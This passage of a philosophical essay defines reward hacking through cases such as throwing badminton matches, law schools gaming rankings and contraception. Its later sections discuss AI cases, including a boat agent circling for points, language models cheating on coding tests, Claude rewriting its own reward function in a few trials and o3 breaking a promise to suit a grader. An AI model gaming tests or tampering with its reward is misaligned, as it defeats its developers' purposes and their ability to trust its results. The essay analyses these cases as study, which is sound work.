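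A second answer is based on how the people in a sport understand its rules. Fred D'Agostino used the word "ethos" for the "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how players and officials apply the rules in practice. Soccer's written rules don't require a player to kick the ball out when someone is hurt, but others will blame her if she doesn't.

Badminton's ethos in 2012 is hard to determine. The Washington Times (2012) called making one's best effort the "Mother of All Unwritten Rules" and wondered why anyone had needed to write it down. But South Korea's coach defended his players by saying that the Chinese had started it. China's coach, Li Yongbo, first apologised, then said he had been taking advantage of the rules. *Lentius, Inferius, Debilius*, an article about athletes who didn't try their best in London, argues that holding back is sometimes a legitimate strategy within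 a game's ethos and sometimes deserves condemnation.

Even a settled ethos may be bad. Suppose coaches had thrown group matches for 20 years and everyone on the circuit had got used to it. On D'Agostino's view, the practice would then seem to be acceptable, but players and spectators could still reasonably think it was ruining the sport.

Robert Simon answered that both rules and customs need interpreting in light of principles that make the best sense of the sport, a view he called broad internalism. He and his colleagues describe competition as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge". An 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn illustrates this approach. Reddy Mack of Louisville crossed home plate, then got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher so that a teammate could score behind him. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and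 Mack had stopped being a runner when he scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Following the text would have encouraged players to wrestle with fielders after scoring, and baseball is a test of running, batting, throwing and catching. The umpire's decision resembles Hand's reading of the tax exemption by its purpose, and the rulemakers later changed the rule to match the decision.

On this view, the pairs were wrong to throw their matches because a match without effort doesn't test anyone. It also implies that the draw was at fault for punishing pairs who played well, a criticism that formalism cannot support. The view also helps explain why few people object when a swimmer eases up near the end of a heat. The heat is meant to select swimmers for the next round, and she has already shown that she belongs there.

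### Fouls and a deliberate fall

A player can also gain an advantage by breaking a rule, as in a deliberate foul. Suppose a basketball player is about to score on a fast break, and a defender holds her to stop the shot. The defender accepts the penalty because it hurts her team less than the basket would.

Strict formalists oppose such fouls and hold that the defender has stopped playing basketball. But the same reasoning implies that a false start ends a sprint, which is hard to believe. Some formalists reply that certain rules define the game while others regulate how it resumes after an infringement. But it is hard to tell which rules are which. In soccer, one handball to stop an attack leads to a free kick, but if all the players handled the ball all the time, they would no longer be playing soccer.

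The ethos depends on who is playing. Professionals largely expect the basketball foul, and a coach may criticise a defender who doesn't commit it, but friends playing in the park could fall out over it. Broad internalists have to ask what the penalty is for. If free throws fairly compensate the other team for the stopped break, and shooting them is also a worthwhile test, the foul may be part of good play. If they are a punishment for spoiling a better contest, the defender has gained an advantage that the rules were meant to deny her. A definition of hacking has to distinguish these two cases, although Holmes's bad man wouldn't care which applied.

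The British cyclist Philip Hindes provided a closer comparison in the same week as the badminton matches. He fell after a poor start in a team sprint heat, and the officials restarted the race. His team went on to win gold. He told reporters he had crashed on purpose to get the restart and that the riders had planned it. The head of the French track team said the rules did not punish this.

A formalist might therefore acquit Hindes, though the cycling rules offered a restart for a "mishap", which a planned crash arguably isn't. A broad internalist would probably say that restarts exist so that bad luck doesn't decide a race. On this view, if his first account was true, he hacked the rule by getting a restart without any bad luck, much as the pairs hacked the draw. Practical Ethics defends the different treatment on the grounds that the two sports had different codes and the players knew it.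 That is a good reason for officials to punish the pairs and not Hindes, but it doesn't show that only the pairs were hacking.

### Glitches allowed and forbidden

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as they can, in categories with different rules. In a category usually called "any%", they may reach the ending by almost any route, generally including glitches, such as a fault in the program that lets a character pass through a wall. A "glitchless" category for the same game forbids them. Slipping through the wall may be brilliant play in any% but would be cheating in a glitchless run.

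Written rules settle most of these questions, so formalism works well here. But if someone discovers a jump onto a ledge that the designers never expected players to reach, the rules may not make clear whether it is a glitch or just a good jump. Runners can then look at how they have treated similar tricks, which is a matter of ethos. They can also ask what the category is supposed to test, as a broad internalist would. If pressing two buttons on the title screen skipped straight to the ending, runners might well ban the trick or give it its own category, because it would leave them no skill to compete in.

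The designers' wishes matter little in an any% run. Runners know the wall was meant to be solid, but they are trying to finish the game as fast as possible. Similarly, if a group of CoastRunners players held a contest for the highest score in an hour, circling in the lagoon would be excellent play, even though it was a failure in OpenAI's experiment.

### A standard that nobody owns

OpenAI's researchers set the standard for their experiment by deciding that they wanted a boat that finished races. The federation could not set the standard for badminton in the same way, although it wrote both the best-efforts rule and the draw. Practical Ethics notes that it also acted as legislator, judge and jury, and had an interest in blaming the players for a problem that its own draw had helped cause. People criticised the draw for being bad for badminton, which makes sense only if the federation can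 be wrong about what is good for the game. If badminton were for whatever the federation wanted, they could have criticised the draw only for failing to give the federation what it wanted.

Generations of players, officials and spectators have shaped the sport's standards. None of them can change those standards alone, but together they can change them over time, as baseball did after Mack's interference. MacIntyre thought that newcomers to a practice have to accept its best standards so far before they can judge their own performance properly, but he didn't think those standards were beyond criticism. A designer can also change her mind, but a player can argue that the whole sport has misunderstood what makes a match good, and may persuade others.

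The players were also bound by the standards, so the full version of the definition covers the pairs in London too. They chose to enter, their opponents and the crowd could expect a real match, and the federation had set out its requirements in its code. Some philosophers go further and hold that sport rests on an agreement among participants, which the Olympic oath makes public. How much blame the players deserve is a separate question, since their coaches may have been responsible. The federation decided that it couldn't legally punish the coaches, and changed its code so that it could in future.

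The main objection to relying on a practice is that its members may never agree about what it is for. People who value amateur sport have often disliked professional coaching and tactical fouls, while professionals tend to see them as part of the job. The philosopher William Morgan treats such outlooks as deep conventions, which give a sport its point in a particular time and place. He also argues that Simon's principles are too vague to guide decisions. Scott Kretchmar objects that excellence is only one of the things that make sport worth playing. With no designer to consult, a badminton lover who thinks the real contest is the tournament and another who thinks it is each match may never agree about Wang and Yu.

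MacIntyre would not have found this surprising, because he thought that a living tradition consists partly of an argument about its own goods. Such an argument still has limits. Savulescu and his critic disagreed about throwing a match, but presumably neither would count poisoning an opponent as strategy. Speedrunners who can't agree about a glitch can set up another category, but an Olympic tournament has only one set of medals, so somebody has to decide whether players may throw a match.

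The federation had already made that choice when it wrote the best-efforts rule. The rule settled what the players owed each other in London, though not what badminton is for. If the purpose of a match is to show who plays better, the pairs would still have hacked the group stage without the rule, but it is much less clear that anyone could have held them to that purpose.

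## Law schools that manage their ranking

Unlike the badminton pairs, who had entered the Olympics and accepted the sport's code, American law schools never entered a contest, but the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks them every year. Muller (2023), in *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability*, notes that the schools had recently pushed back. Yale and Harvard announced in 2022 that they would stop sending the magazine their data, and it kept ranking them using publicly available data.

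According to the University of Texas School of Law's *Measuring What Matters* (2025), the magazine insisted that its rankings were meant to measure the quality of schools, much as Consumer Reports does for other products. It started with reputation surveys and later added figures such as new students' college grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores.

A high rank brings a school more applicants. In Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings*, the legal commentator David Lat says deans often dismiss the rankings but have to care about them because other people do.

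### What Espeland and Sauder found

The best-known study of these rankings is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They interviewed more than 200 people, including students, deans and other administrators, and read online discussions among law school applicants. *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review for the American Association of University Professors, says that no major study had previously measured how rankings affect an institution's core mission.

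The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen summarises their findings in *Value Capture* (2024). Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on academic research, others on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to find out about these differences, which often made them think about why they wanted to be lawyers. After the rankings appeared, most applicants relied mainly on them. A school that stuck to a mission outside the magazine's formula fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula, which gave the most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment.

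Some schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, which changed who enrolled. Others put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine didn't count at the time. Suppose nine students have LSAT scores of 150, 152, 154 and so on up to 166, with a median of 158. If the school moves the two lowest scorers to a part-time programme, the median of the seven who are counted is 160, though the same nine people are studying there.

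Interviews are good for learning why administrators did these things, but less useful for estimating how many schools did them. Some administrators may also have blamed the rankings for changes they would have made anyway. People who discuss law schools online probably care more about rank than other applicants do.

### Rejecting the best applicants

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* claims that universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective. It cites a 2001 Wall Street Journal article by Daniel Golden, with a headline about colleges "Accepting Only the Students Likely to Enroll". So the rejected applicants were strong students whom a college expected to go elsewhere.

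An invented example shows why this would help. A college has 400 places and 2,000 applicants. Only one in ten of the 300 strongest applicants would accept an offer, compared with half of the others.

| Policy | Applicants | Offers needed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make offers to all 300 strongest | 2,000 | 1,040 | 52% |
| Reject all 300 strongest | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Make offers to all 300, but persuade 600 more people to apply and reject them | 2,600 | 1,040 | 40% |

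Rejecting the strongest applicants costs the college 30 excellent students. Recruiting people to reject costs it none, although 600 people have applied for nothing.

*A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026) separately supports the claim about recruiting. It quotes Nguyen's book *The Score* on law schools that spent heavily on "encouraging unlikely applicants to apply" so that they could reject more people. But this doesn't show that any school rejected strong applicants.

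There is much less evidence that universities reject the most qualified applicants to look selective. A newspaper report can show that some colleges turned away strong applicants, but not how common this was, and a college might have other reasons. For example, a college with exactly 400 beds to fill can plan more easily around applicants who are likely to come. The claim also fits law schools poorly, because entering test scores count for so much in their ranking formula that a school would usually want any high scorer it could get. Some colleges probably did reject strong applicants partly to look selective, but the claim is too broad as a description of universities in general.

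### One school under three deans

Suppose a law school in a poor city was founded to train lawyers who would work there. Its students run a free clinic for tenants facing eviction.

Its first dean, Ruth, ignores the ranking, and the school comes 140th. The school gets little reward from the ranking and hasn't engaged in reward hacking. If it had risen because its teaching improved, that wouldn't have been reward hacking either, because the ranking is supposed to reflect quality.

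The next dean, Martin, also thinks the ranking is silly, but donations are falling and he is afraid the clinic will close. He moves the weakest applicants into an evening programme that the ranking doesn't count, the school rises to 110th, and he spends the new donations on the clinic. He has achieved his own aims, but the ranking is meant to show applicants how good the schools are, and his school rose without getting better, so this is reward hacking under the thin version.

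The full version is harder to apply, because a magazine can't impose duties on a school just by ranking it. But Martin knows that applicants will rely on the school's rank, so he has a duty not to mislead them. That duty concerns the ranking's purpose, so the full version plausibly covers him too.

Ten years later the dean is Helen. She and her staff want a high rank for its own sake, and when asked what the school is for, she says it is for getting into the top 50. She closes the clinic because it adds nothing to the school's ranking score, and spends the money on scholarships for students with high test scores from other states, few of whom will stay in the city. The school is now 70th.

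If the standard comes from the school's own aims, Helen has met it, because she can't fail it by getting a better rank, whatever she does to get it. Martin could have failed his own standard, for instance if the evening students had learned less and made worse lawyers for the city. Under this definition, then, Helen doesn't seem to be reward hacking, even though she is the dean who has strayed furthest from what the school was founded to do.

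### Taking over a value ready-made

Nguyen calls what happened to Helen's school value capture. It has three conditions.

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Its surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that part of life.

The agent can be a group. Nguyen's first example is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit goals.

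A person can rely heavily on a measure without value capture. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform may look for a highly ranked school because its name will give her influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches the work better. Nguyen also says perverse incentives could explain the law schools' behavior, since administrators had to pursue rank even if their own values hadn't changed. He thinks the students are a clearer case of value capture, since most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly.

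Martin was responding to incentives, while Helen's school has been captured. The two may be hard to tell apart by their actions, because both would move weak applicants into an uncounted programme. But if the magazine stopped publishing its rankings, Martin would be relieved, while Helen would look for another ranking to climb. Incentives explain very little in one of Nguyen's examples. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life and published the ranking with a long report on its limitations. Governments became very keen to rise in the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their position.

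### Why it might be bad for you

Nguyen begins his argument that value capture is harmful with how people find values that suit them. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks we try out a goal for a while and notice whether we are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do with as much control as possible, and came home happy.

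Institutions' measures can't adapt to one person in this way, because they have to mean the same thing to officials who have never met and give results that are easy to add up. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how much land it was. A distant official can use acres much more easily, although ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry.

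Someone who adopts an institution's measure as her own value therefore gets something designed for officials, and she can't adjust it as she learns how it suits her. She can't change how a Fitbit counts steps or how the magazine weights test scores. She may have chosen the measure freely, but Nguyen compares this to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the only options are to take all of it or none. He argues that adopting a measure this way has a drawback we tend to miss, though he doesn't claim that it is always a mistake. He also considers a separate argument, that shaping our own values is good in itself, but leaves it undecided.

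Nguyen's argument works better for a person than for a law school. He extends it to groups as long as there are accessible signs of how well the group is doing. Helen's school might show all the usual signs of doing well, such as full classes, generous donors and cheerful staff. But the tenants have lost the most, and they don't belong to the school. The argument gives an applicant a good reason not to care only about rank, but it doesn't capture the main complaint about Helen.

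It also isn't an argument about reward hacking, which can happen without capture, as it did in Martin's case. An applicant who cares only about rank and gets into the top school with honest grades is captured but hasn't hacked anything.

In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Nguyen also asks why keeping score is so much fun in games. The University of Utah, where he teaches, quotes him asking why scoring systems "drain the life out of everything" in official rankings. According to Publishers Weekly, he argues that scoring in games lets players solve problems creatively, while institutions rely on data that are easy to measure but flatten what people value. *Value Capture* suggests that this is partly because games offer only a brief refuge from the complexity of ordinary values. People who spend an hour circling a lagoon in CoastRunners for the highest score can then put the game away,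 whereas Helen has no other aim for the school to return to.

### Managers who lose sight of the strategy

Some captured agents still remember what they wanted. Nguyen describes an academic who would still say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges an article's success by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the academic substitutes the measure for his values only when he applies them to a particular case.

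Accounting researchers have studied something similar in experiments and call it surrogation. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler asked people to act as managers of a company that used measures to track its strategy. In a 2012 paper, they found that participants were more inclined to treat the measure as the strategy itself when their pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. In a 2013 paper, they found less surrogation among participants who had helped choose the strategy. The exercises were short, so they are better evidence that people confuse a measure with what it measures than that people's values change permanently.

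The working definition applies easily to a dean who makes this mistake. She thinks she is improving legal education and takes the school's rank as proof. If someone shows her that the students are learning less than before, she will have to admit that she has failed by her own standard. Only a dean like Helen, who no longer wants anything from the school except its rank, can say that she had no other goal to fail at.

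### Good reasons to borrow a measure

People often adopt outside measures on purpose, and many benefit. Someone who has meant to learn Spanish for years may finally do so because a language app gives her points. She knows the points are crude, but when she relied on her own finely tuned values, she never got past the first lesson. Nguyen accepts that people choose such systems to overcome weakness of will, and that this can seem to give them more control over their lives.

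Large groups also need goals that everyone can understand. When humanities departments at Nguyen's university were fighting budget cuts, they agreed to seek 5 percent more faculty posts. He wanted to push for creative work too, but nobody knew how to track creativity over the years. He thinks the loss can be worth accepting for causes such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, but much less so for musical taste or family life.

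An outside measure may even correct an agent's own values. Suppose Ruth's school was proud of serving the city but had never checked whether its graduates found work. Those values suited the staff but harmed the students. The staff might first look into the problem after seeing a published employment rate of 40 percent.

So adopting a measure isn't in itself reward hacking. The language learner who earns her points by practising Spanish is doing what the points are meant to encourage. Repeating the easiest lesson every night to keep her score up doesn't serve that purpose, even if she now cares only about the score.

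### Whose standard is left?

One could judge Helen by what applicants need from a ranking, rather than by a standard that comes from her school. She can't change what they need by caring only about rank, just as the student who copied her homework couldn't escape the teacher's standard by losing interest in chemistry. If Helen's scholarships raised the school's rank without improving the education it offers, she hacked the ranking under the thin version and, because she has a duty not to mislead applicants, under the full version too. Closing the clinic may be a separate wrong to the city.

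This requires some idea of what a good law school is, and people disagree about that. In an abstract in TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News* (2026), Madhavi Sunder lists scholarship and teaching on society's most pressing problems, opportunity for all students, and a commitment to service. An applicant with large debts may care more about a well-paid job. Teaching, at least, can be checked by comparing how a school's students do with how they would likely have done elsewhere. In April 2026 the top position in the ranking changed for the first time in decades, and TaxProf Blog's *Access Lex Offers a New Ranking System* (2026) points out that the figures behind such changes don't isolate what a school contributes to its students' success. If 95 percent of a school's graduates pass the bar exam, but just as many of them would have passed after studying anywhere else, the school has added nothing to the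 pass rate. A school with a 75 percent pass rate has done much more for its students if only 60 percent of them were likely to pass.

Applicants may be captured too. If they want only the highest-ranked school, Helen is giving them that, and they may not feel misled. But a tenant who hires one of her graduates still needs a lawyer who knows housing law.

The school's earlier aims could also provide the standard. Helen inherited buildings and money that donors gave to train lawyers for the city, and those donors have reason to complain. But old aims can be bad, and a school founded to educate only men was right to change. This standard also wouldn't help with a new school whose investors only ever wanted a high rank.

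One could instead ask what the school would endorse on reflection. A sensible Fitbit user sometimes asks whether the steps are making her healthier, and Helen's staff could ask a similar question about the ranking. They might be dismayed if the school drifted into its present aim without anyone deciding on it. But the teachers who cared most about the clinic have probably left, and those who remain may look carefully at what the school has become and approve. Their approval wouldn't make the school's rank more informative to applicants.

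John and Shelley are harder to judge than Helen, because nobody else relies on their step counts. If they now prefer the steps to the opera, we could say they have failed only by the standard of their own earlier or considered wishes.

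## Contraception and natural selection

A couple who use contraception usually succeed by their own standards, because they wanted sex without a child and got it. Some people still call this reward hacking since, on the usual evolutionary account, natural selection made sex pleasant because the pleasure led our ancestors to have more children. Writers on AI often warn that if natural selection produced people who pursue pleasure instead of reproduction, training could produce machines that pursue something other than what their developers wanted.

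The reward is pleasure, and the couple's own brains supply it. Nobody set the supposed standard, reproduction. Natural selection occurs when some inherited traits lead to more surviving offspring than others, and it involves no intention about how anyone uses those traits. The couple may know why sex is pleasant and could choose to have more children, but few people think the evolutionary explanation obliges them to. By contrast, the Lego arm's designers wanted something specific, but the arm had no way to learn what it was.

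The Catholic Church teaches that contraception wrongly defeats the purpose of sex. Its argument appeals to God's design, and a creator would be an author with a strong claim to authority. Someone who accepts this teaching can easily apply the full version of the definition, but the argument doesn't work if natural selection replaces the creator.

The standard would also be unclear. "Reproduction" could mean births, children who grow up, or copies of one's genes in later generations. Contraception can increase reproduction by the last measure. A couple who use it to space out three children, and raise them all, may end up with more grandchildren than a couple who have eight and can't feed them.

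### Breeding lighter moths

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that genetic fitness was never the target of human evolution. Fitness is roughly the number of copies of a gene that reach the next generation. Inclusive fitness also counts copies that survive because a carrier helped relatives who share the gene.

Sotala starts by noting that selection favours different traits at different times. Light-coloured peppered moths were once the norm in England because birds had trouble seeing them. Dark moths spread when factory soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. Describing all this as "selection for fitness" uses the same phrase for both the change and its reversal.

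Selection can even make a population less fertile. In one of his textbook examples, some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The trees take over, but they use so much energy growing trunks, and shade one another so much, that they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

His main example is a breeder with 100 moths who likes light ones. Suppose one gene controls colour and has a light and a dark variant. There are 36 moths with two light copies, 48 with one of each, and 16 with two dark copies. The breeder breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the original 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light variant's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120, or 45, and the dark variant's is 32.5.

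The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness figures show how strongly he favoured it. It would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness, since whatever he favoured would have had the higher fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It argues that four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, all measure the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

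The breeder would be disappointed if the next generation turned out dark, while the birds want a meal and don't care what colour moths are. The sums don't include this difference.

Sotala then argues that people still mostly pursue what selection favoured in them. The desire for sex was never enough to produce grown children, because a newborn needs years of care. Long before modern contraception, parents limited their families by neglect or infanticide. Children are an asset to farmers but more of a burden to foragers, who tend to have smaller families. On his account, selection gave people many desires, including for sex, children and making art, and a way of weighing them that depends on their circumstances. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority had or wanted them.

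### Replies to Sotala

One critic objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Sotala agreed that the two aren't equivalent. The critic also pointed out that a man could father hundreds of children with almost no effort by donating to sperm banks. Most men can work this out, yet hardly any do it. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection could not have favoured using them.

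That explains the men's behaviour, but it doesn't quite answer another reply, that the problem is precisely that our desires have stayed the same. They once led reliably to children, but in new surroundings they don't. The Hanoi officials had a similar problem with rat tails, which showed that a rat was dead until people started cutting them off live ones.

Other critics reject the common claim because they think people pursue reproduction fairly well. Humans vastly outnumber the other apes. Noble families planned marriages for generations to extend their bloodlines, and avoiding an unwanted birth can leave more for the children a couple already have. But a large population doesn't by itself show that people are pursuing reproduction, since better farming and medicine also increase a population. Sotala acknowledges that birth rates in many countries are now too low to replace the population,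 but notes that this has been true for only a short time.

There is also a case for treating genes as if they had aims. Evolutionary ecologists often assume that natural selection maximises some measure of fitness, which helps them predict how animals behave. For example, asking how raising sisters would spread a worker bee's genes can help explain why workers do this instead of having young of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this kind of reasoning more generally. We can predict that a smoke alarm will sound when there is smoke by assuming that it does what it was designed to do, even if we don't know what is inside it.

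This is a good reason to talk about genes' aims when making predictions. It doesn't give us a standard for judging the couple, partly because the genes in one body can have different "aims". A gene on a man's Y chromosome would spread faster if he had only sons, but most of his other genes wouldn't. And even if genes really did have aims, thwarting them might be no more a failure than spoiling an opponent's plan in chess.

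### What pleasure is for

Philosophers of biology can say what something is for without mentioning a designer or an aim. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Buller's *Etiological theories* quotes a fuller statement in which she says that the effect must have contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the selection of the genes behind the trait.

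This makes function depend on history, so a thing can have a function it can't perform. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that theories without history deal poorly with such cases. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive. In this sense the heart fails to meet a standard, though nobody set the standard and the heart isn't to blame.

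If sexual pleasure spread because it led to children, then on this view it is for reproduction, and the thin version again has a standard. This is uncertain, though, because pleasure has a chain of effects. It leads people to have sex, sex sometimes leads to conception, and conception may lead to a child who grows up. Selection depended on the whole chain, just as it depended on the heart pumping, the blood carrying oxygen and the animal living long enough to breed. We normally say that the heart's function is to pump. If we treat pleasure in the same way, its function is to get people to have sex, and the couple's pleasure has performed that function perfectly.

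Sexual pleasure may also have more than one function. If it helped ancestral couples stay together and look after their children, then keeping couples close is one of its functions, and contraception doesn't interfere with that. In a later paper, Millikan contrasts proper functions with Cummins functions, named after the philosopher Robert Cummins, which depend on what a part contributes to some ability of the larger system. She places exaptations (traits that have acquired a new use) and useful by-products of selection in the second group. So keeping couples close could be a Cummins function of sexual pleasure even if it had nothing to do with why that pleasure evolved. The function we identify would then depend on which ability we wanted to explain.

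Even if reproduction were the only function of sexual pleasure, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to serve that function. Sotala lists sexual jealousy among the traits that selection favoured. If its function is to keep rivals away from a partner, then a man who controls his jealousy and lets his wife have dinner with an old friend is frustrating that function. Hardly anyone would say that he has neglected a duty. He can ask whether the function of his jealousy is worth serving, just as the couple can ask whether the function of sexual pleasure is.

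So the couple hack a reward under the thin version only if an effect the reward was selected for counts as what it is "there to serve", and the relevant effect is having children. They don't hack it under the full version.

A theory of function can also cover both biology and engineering. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes one that Goblot, a French philosopher, proposed at the beginning of the twentieth century. Goblot held that functions are selected effects, and he counted intelligent design as a kind of selection. A theory like his could explain what sexual pleasure and a game's score are for, but we would still have to ask whether someone had chosen the effect and could hold anyone to it.

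### Training by reward

The comparison with evolution also bears on what trained systems pursue. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't assume a program trained by reward will pursue reward. In his example, you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were mostly about your friends, the nearby shop and the slice in front of you. The experience does little to make you want the reward itself unless you were also thinking about it.

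Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing when it recognised and picked up the rubbish. If the robot later learns about the button, it may have no reason to seize it, because its training built habits of collecting rubbish. The robot may even avoid the button, since pressing it would change those habits and leave rubbish lying around.

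Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for inclusive fitness, he says, but didn't produce creatures that pursue it. Sotala would dispute that evolution selected for inclusive fitness, and if he is right, people aren't a clear example of selection for one thing producing creatures that want another. Turner's second answer doesn't depend on evolution. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of these the robot will pursue.

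His argument is mainly about one family of training methods, and it allows exceptions. For example, a person who keeps thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be could gradually come to care about the reward itself. Turner has also criticised comparisons with people who cheat for money, because those people already want money, whereas a program at the start of training doesn't want reward and is only changed by it.

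In people, too, the reward signal they learn from may differ from what they want. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as retinal signals are evidence about an object's distance. The mind tries to estimate the value rather than maximise the signal. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite. On this account, a signal misleads us when it makes us overestimate something's value, and we can discount it once we know how it arose, as we do with an optical illusion. The couple already know that there will be no child, and they usually value the sex no less for it, which suggests that reproduction wasn't the value they were estimating.

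### Do cheating models want reward?

When language models began cheating on coding tests, many people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) replies that a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence against a strong urge to tamper, but a model could also pick ordinary actions because they bring reward. A model's own words may not reveal this, since "to get higher reward" may only mean "to do well", and Turner says that nobody knows how to test for it reliably.

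Turner also admits he was wrong in 2022, when he thought that a program would know nothing about reward early in training and that training therefore couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. Language models have already read about reward before that training begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. A model would count as evidence against him only if it chose reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The late version of o3 that broke a promise to suit the grader wouldn't meet that test, because it didn't interfere with the grading.

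Those who expect reward-seeking point out that it is one simple goal that suits every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes this argument but calls the outcome far from certain. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, turns the idea into a small mathematical model. Suppose a language model reasons about how to get reward in a share p of its attempts. If those attempts earn s on average and the others earn l, its expected reward on a task is

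p × s + (1 − p) × l.

If p is 1 percent, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, the result is 0.402. Training raises p as long as s is higher than l, but it also improves the ordinary skill behind l. On a single task, l may catch up before p has grown much. With a thousand different tasks, the skill learned on one may not help on the next, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help on all of them. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking wins once the tasks are varied enough, and a lower starting p requires more variety. These results depend on assumptions that the post describes as possibly unrealistic, although it reports that reasoning about what the grader rewards has appeared in real training.

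Another objection uses a program that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple program trained while the left lever gives the reward will keep choosing left after the reward moves to the right. But a program with a memory of its past rewards, trained by the same method while the reward moves back and forth, can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and it then does so without further training. It adjusts its choices to get reward, even though the training method does no planning, just as evolution produced people who plan without doing any planning itself. The objection seems a fair criticism of any general rule that reward can't become a goal, and Turner's own exceptions allow for it.

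In the LessWrong discussion of Turner's 2025 essay, one participant thought that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another doubted that anyone expects a model to care about the literal signal, any more than we expect people to spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. A third found it plausible that a model would care about the signal, and compared this to drug addiction. One participant also questioned whether the distinction matters when a model cannot alter its reward, since either kind of model would then behave in much the same way. Someone replied that developers who were confident their model wanted the reward itself should plan quite differently, for example by working harder to make the reward function robust.

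The distinction matters little for defining reward hacking, whatever its importance for developers. The boat hacked its reward whether or not it wanted points, because it got them in a way that did not serve the researchers' purpose. A model that did want reward could still earn it without hacking, by writing code that works.

### Makers with intentions

If Turner is right that a reward is a tool for shaping behaviour, we can still ask what the person using the tool wanted. A trainer who wants her dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a biscuit for lifting its front paws slightly. She doesn't care about slightly raised paws, but she knows what the biscuits are for. OpenAI's researchers also knew what the points were for, so they could look at the circling boat and say it wasn't what they wanted. Nobody can make that judgment for natural selection, because it has no one's purpose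 behind it. It left a record of which effects helped our ancestors reproduce, though we can be wrong about that record.

This is a reason to treat makers with intentions differently when we ask where a standard comes from, but it doesn't yet show that their creations are obliged to follow those intentions. Suppose breeders spend a century producing dogs that love to retrieve ducks, and one of the dogs lives in a city and fetches tennis balls all day, getting the pleasure without the ducks. The thin version may count this as reward hacking because the breeders had a purpose, but the dog has no obligation to fulfill it.

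A dog can't understand what its breeders wanted, but the same point can apply to a person who does understand what her parents wanted. Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over the farm, and they raise her to enjoy working outdoors. She understands perfectly well what they hoped for, but she becomes a mountain guide.

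## Drugs, and television watched to avoid thinking

The farming couple had a purpose in mind for their daughter's love of outdoor work. Someone who takes a drug for pleasure both gives the reward and receives it, so it is harder to see who else could have a say in its purpose. Yet people often cite heroin as an example of human reward hacking. This comparison comes largely from some experiments on rats.

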